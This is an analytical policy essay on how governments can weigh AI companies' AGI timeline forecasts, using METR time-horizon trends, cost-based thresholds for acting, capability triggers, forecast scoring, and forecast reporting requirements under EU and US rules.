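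Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND rates the common signals about AGI by how robust they are. It rates trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates "high". It rates the continuation of scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more data and computing, "medium", and specific dates and economic forecasts "low". These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's prose, under the direction of researchers who checked the citations. But the ranking fits what happened in 2025 and 2026, when the general direction of the forecasts proved much more reliable than the exact dates.

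### Checking the answer against trends and outsiders

One way to check OpenAI's target is to extrapolate METR's time horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling every 110 days from 27 hours in November 2026, it will reach about 620 hours by the end of March 2028. That is more than 15 working weeks, long enough for a real research project.

OpenAI's own data suggest a later date. Its agents can manage tasks of only about three hours at a similar success rate, and at METR's pace of growth they would reach about 85 hours, or two working weeks, by March 2028. Even that projection may be too optimistic, because the gap between METR's tests and company work seems to be widening. OpenAI's figures also describe work much closer to what an automated researcher would do. They are a good reason to keep the estimate nearer to 20 percent than to 27.

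Ignoring the companies' forecasts instead of discounting them would have made readers' own forecasts worse in 2025 and 2026. Amodei expected his prediction about code to come true in 4.5 months, and it took about ten at Anthropic. A sceptic who expected it to take more than 15.5 months was therefore further off than he was. Todd's rule, applied to the same prediction, gives a range of 4.5 to 13.5 months, which includes the actual time.

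Deferring to outside experts would have caused errors too. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026, including one about METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, a stricter standard than the usual 50 percent. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published its next measurement, 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already included nearly all of that expected growth.

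Sarma and colleagues describe a similar miss in an earlier experiment, which Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated how well AI would score on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The superforecasters missed by the most, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine-learning researchers had improved. Outsiders' forecasts therefore need correcting too, usually in the opposite direction from those of company leaders.

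Some outsiders' forecasts of benchmark scores, such as those in the Epoch AI survey, need very little correction. An official should choose outside forecasters by their record on AI, not by their seniority or their record on elections. The panel's longer forecasts are harder to correct. Its median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it comes this century, and gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039. The panel's short-range forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, which is a reason to move those dates earlier, but they don't show by how much.

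### The probability at which to act

How sure an official needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Acting makes sense when the expected harm of being unprepared is larger than the expected waste of preparing for nothing, which happens above this probability:

threshold = cost of acting too early ÷ (cost of acting too early + cost of acting too late)

The table applies it to three possible responses to an automated AI researcher, with invented costs.

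| Measure | Cost if the government acts and the system doesn't come | Cost if the government doesn't act and it does | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a team to test advanced AI | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.4% |
| Require approval before AI runs research unsupervised | $1 billion | $3 billion | 25% |
| Close a programme that trains new AI researchers | $3 billion | $1 billion | 75% |

The testing team is worth hiring whether the estimate is 27, 20 or even 5 percent, so the official doesn't have to settle whether OpenAI is exaggerating. Closing the training programme would be a mistake even at 60 percent, the estimate after the statement against interest. OpenAI's credibility matters only for the approval rule, whose threshold falls between 20 and 27 percent. Because the estimates are so close to that threshold, a sensible government would draft the rule while paying for better evidence.

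The harm from preparing too late or regulating too early can be harder to estimate than the probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that a failure to prepare would be vivid and easy to blame on someone, while the harms of premature rules are spread out and slow to appear. For example, barriers to open models concentrate power, and nobody can count the research they prevent. The review also warns that a possible catastrophe can justify almost any spending. If being unprepared would cost $1 trillion, the approval rule would be worth having even at a probability of 0.1 percent, and almost no evidence could show that it wasn't worthwhile.

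They propose starting with measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as technical staff in government, systems for tracking progress and the ability to test models. They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is good advice for cheap measures. It doesn't help much with the approval rule, which would do real harm if the government adopted it too early. Deciding on measures of that kind requires a rough probability.

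### Waiting for the ability instead of the date

Policymakers can avoid relying on a forecast date by writing rules that take effect when AI demonstrates an ability. If an automated researcher arrives in 2035 instead of 2028, the rule takes effect seven years later. Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different policies. Security measures should depend on what models can do, even before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for workers can be triggered by job losses and falling wages. Funding for research and training should continue whatever the latest forecast, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

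In a June 2026 framework for jobs policy, Anthropic (2026) proposes triggers of this kind, with policies for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and higher. At 5 percent it suggests insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, and at 10 percent longer unemployment benefits that start automatically. The company also says it "can't forecast with confidence" where AI's abilities will be even a few years from now. Fifteen months earlier it had told the public that it expected powerful AI within two years. The two statements are compatible if "expect" meant a probability a little over 50 percent, but officials who read only the earlier one would not have known how unsure the company was.

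One weakness of triggers is that the response takes time. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let the government stop dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's latest pace, the time horizon doubles five times in 18 months, making it about 32 times as long. A government that wanted such measures in force when models could do four-week projects (160 hours of work) would have to begin when they could do only five hours of work, and METR measured a time horizon of nearly five hours in December 2025.

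So policymakers who use a trigger don't need a forecast about 2035, but they still need one that covers the time their response takes. Legislators can shorten that time by passing a law in advance and having it take effect only when the trigger is met. Some measures can't wait for the trigger. Anthropic notes that many American states still pay unemployment benefits through old computer systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic, and that savings accounts meant to support workers need years to grow.

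The trigger also has to be clear. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines once AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second condition may already have been met, depending on how the work is measured. OpenAI's agents were doing 85 percent of the work in its research organisation in November, measured in workdays, but a month earlier they couldn't complete most tasks of two to four hours without help.

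The RAND review warns against letting such indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy hardly changed each time. The review suggests using the indicators to structure regular assessments instead. This keeps officials from responding foolishly to a badly chosen number, but it also makes it easier for them to do nothing. For a few severe dangers, an automatic rule seems safer, as long as someone outside the company takes the measurement.

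### Forecasts worth asking for

In an article for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt judged Amodei's forecast about code to be wrong but was glad that Amodei had made one. He worried that criticism like his would teach leaders to avoid specific predictions, and promised to go out of his way to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term ones. His reasoning is sound, because if critics only punish clear forecasts that fail, leaders are safest being vague, as Jensen Huang was when he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.

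Greenblatt wants forecasts that look three to 12 months ahead and have clear resolution criteria. He would ask companies which software tasks AI will be able to do alone and how much it will speed up their engineers. He thinks the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure because nobody knows how to convert it into productivity. Sarma and colleagues similarly propose forecasting tournaments about events six to 24 months away. They want the questions to use standard wording, since a change in wording can move the median answer by decades.

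A good forecast from OpenAI might be that there is a 70 percent chance that, by 30 June 2027, its agents will complete without help at least half of the research tasks that take a person a full working day. OpenAI already collects most of the data it would need to check this.

When forecasts are stated as probabilities and scored, exaggeration lowers the score a forecaster can expect. Suppose a company leader privately gives an event a 60 percent chance. Under the logarithmic score, the leader can expect an average of −0.97 bits for forecasting 60 percent and −1.42 for forecasting 90 percent. The difference of 0.45 bits is small for one forecast but adds up to 9 bits over 20. This penalty matters to a company only if investors and officials look at the scores. A company could also fill its record with easy predictions, so scorers should give credit for beating a simple trend or a group of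 outside forecasters.

A record of this kind would show whose forecasts about the next year to believe. In a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored from 2011 to 2015, some people and methods consistently did much better than average. Sarma and colleagues want to use such results to weight longer-term forecasts, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how, because skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting AGI.

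Where a company publishes a forecast also matters. Greenblatt puts little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, but he believes precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe how the company tested a new model, because more people and procedures guard against false statements there. A company could add a page of forecasts to each system card, keep old forecasts visible and mark those that failed. If Anthropic no longer believed its predicted date for powerful AI, Greenblatt especially wanted the company to revise it during 2026 instead of waiting for the date to pass.

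When a company makes a request alongside a forecast, officials should ask what date it predicts if the request is granted and what date if it is refused. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker can't learn from a bare probability whether any action would change it. When Anthropic asked the White House for 50 gigawatts of power, it could have said when it expected powerful AI both with and without the extra power. The government would have learned more about the request from the difference between those dates than from either date alone.

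### What laws and bills ask companies to report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, contains the clearest request for forecasts. Companies that sign it sort dangerous abilities into tiers of risk and agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Whenever they update the document containing these estimates, they must record what changed and why, including any change to a forecast date.

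Estimates given to regulators would be especially useful because companies have a reason to give regulators later dates than they give investors. A company that tells a regulator it is about to reach a dangerous tier can expect closer attention. If the two dates matched, that would be good evidence that the company believed them.

Outsiders may never be able to make the comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the code, defines three tiers for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The top tier covers a model that does most complex projects better than the most expert people and can work alone for long periods. A date for that tier would effectively be a forecast of something close to powerful AI. The summary has no section on when OpenAI expects to reach its tiers, though the version for the regulator may include one. METR's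 (2025) template for such frameworks has a section for these dates that companies are free to copy.

European officials have shown little sign of making the estimates a priority. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July companies and officials discussed monitoring after release, competition from unsafe rivals and copyright, but it doesn't mention timelines. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for studying where the technology was heading, and had asked for a dedicated foresight unit.

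American laws and proposals focus on present risks and measurements. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A House bill from June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). None of these descriptions mentions a requirement to forecast.

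The most important measurement for judging the forecast dates is how much AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to a sudden jump in ability, and want companies to track it in a standard form that they could share. They expect companies to hesitate, because the first to publish would help its rivals and might attract regulators. A law requiring every company to publish this measurement would solve part of that problem. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In its framework on jobs, Anthropic also supports reporting requirements for AI companies, including itself, but these would cover how customers use AI and what happens to workers.

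*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills now before Congress or in draft. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent organisations to check models, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see internal measurements. The White House has also set a deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors, who could check a company's figures on research speed if their contracts gave them access.

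The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring a forecast. It would let a government standards body make companies set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, and then keep to them. A company that set a low limit to reassure the public would have to slow down if its models improved faster, so its choice would reveal how much progress it thought possible. It would probably ask for a higher limit than it expected to need, so officials should treat the limit as the top of the company's range rather than its best guess.
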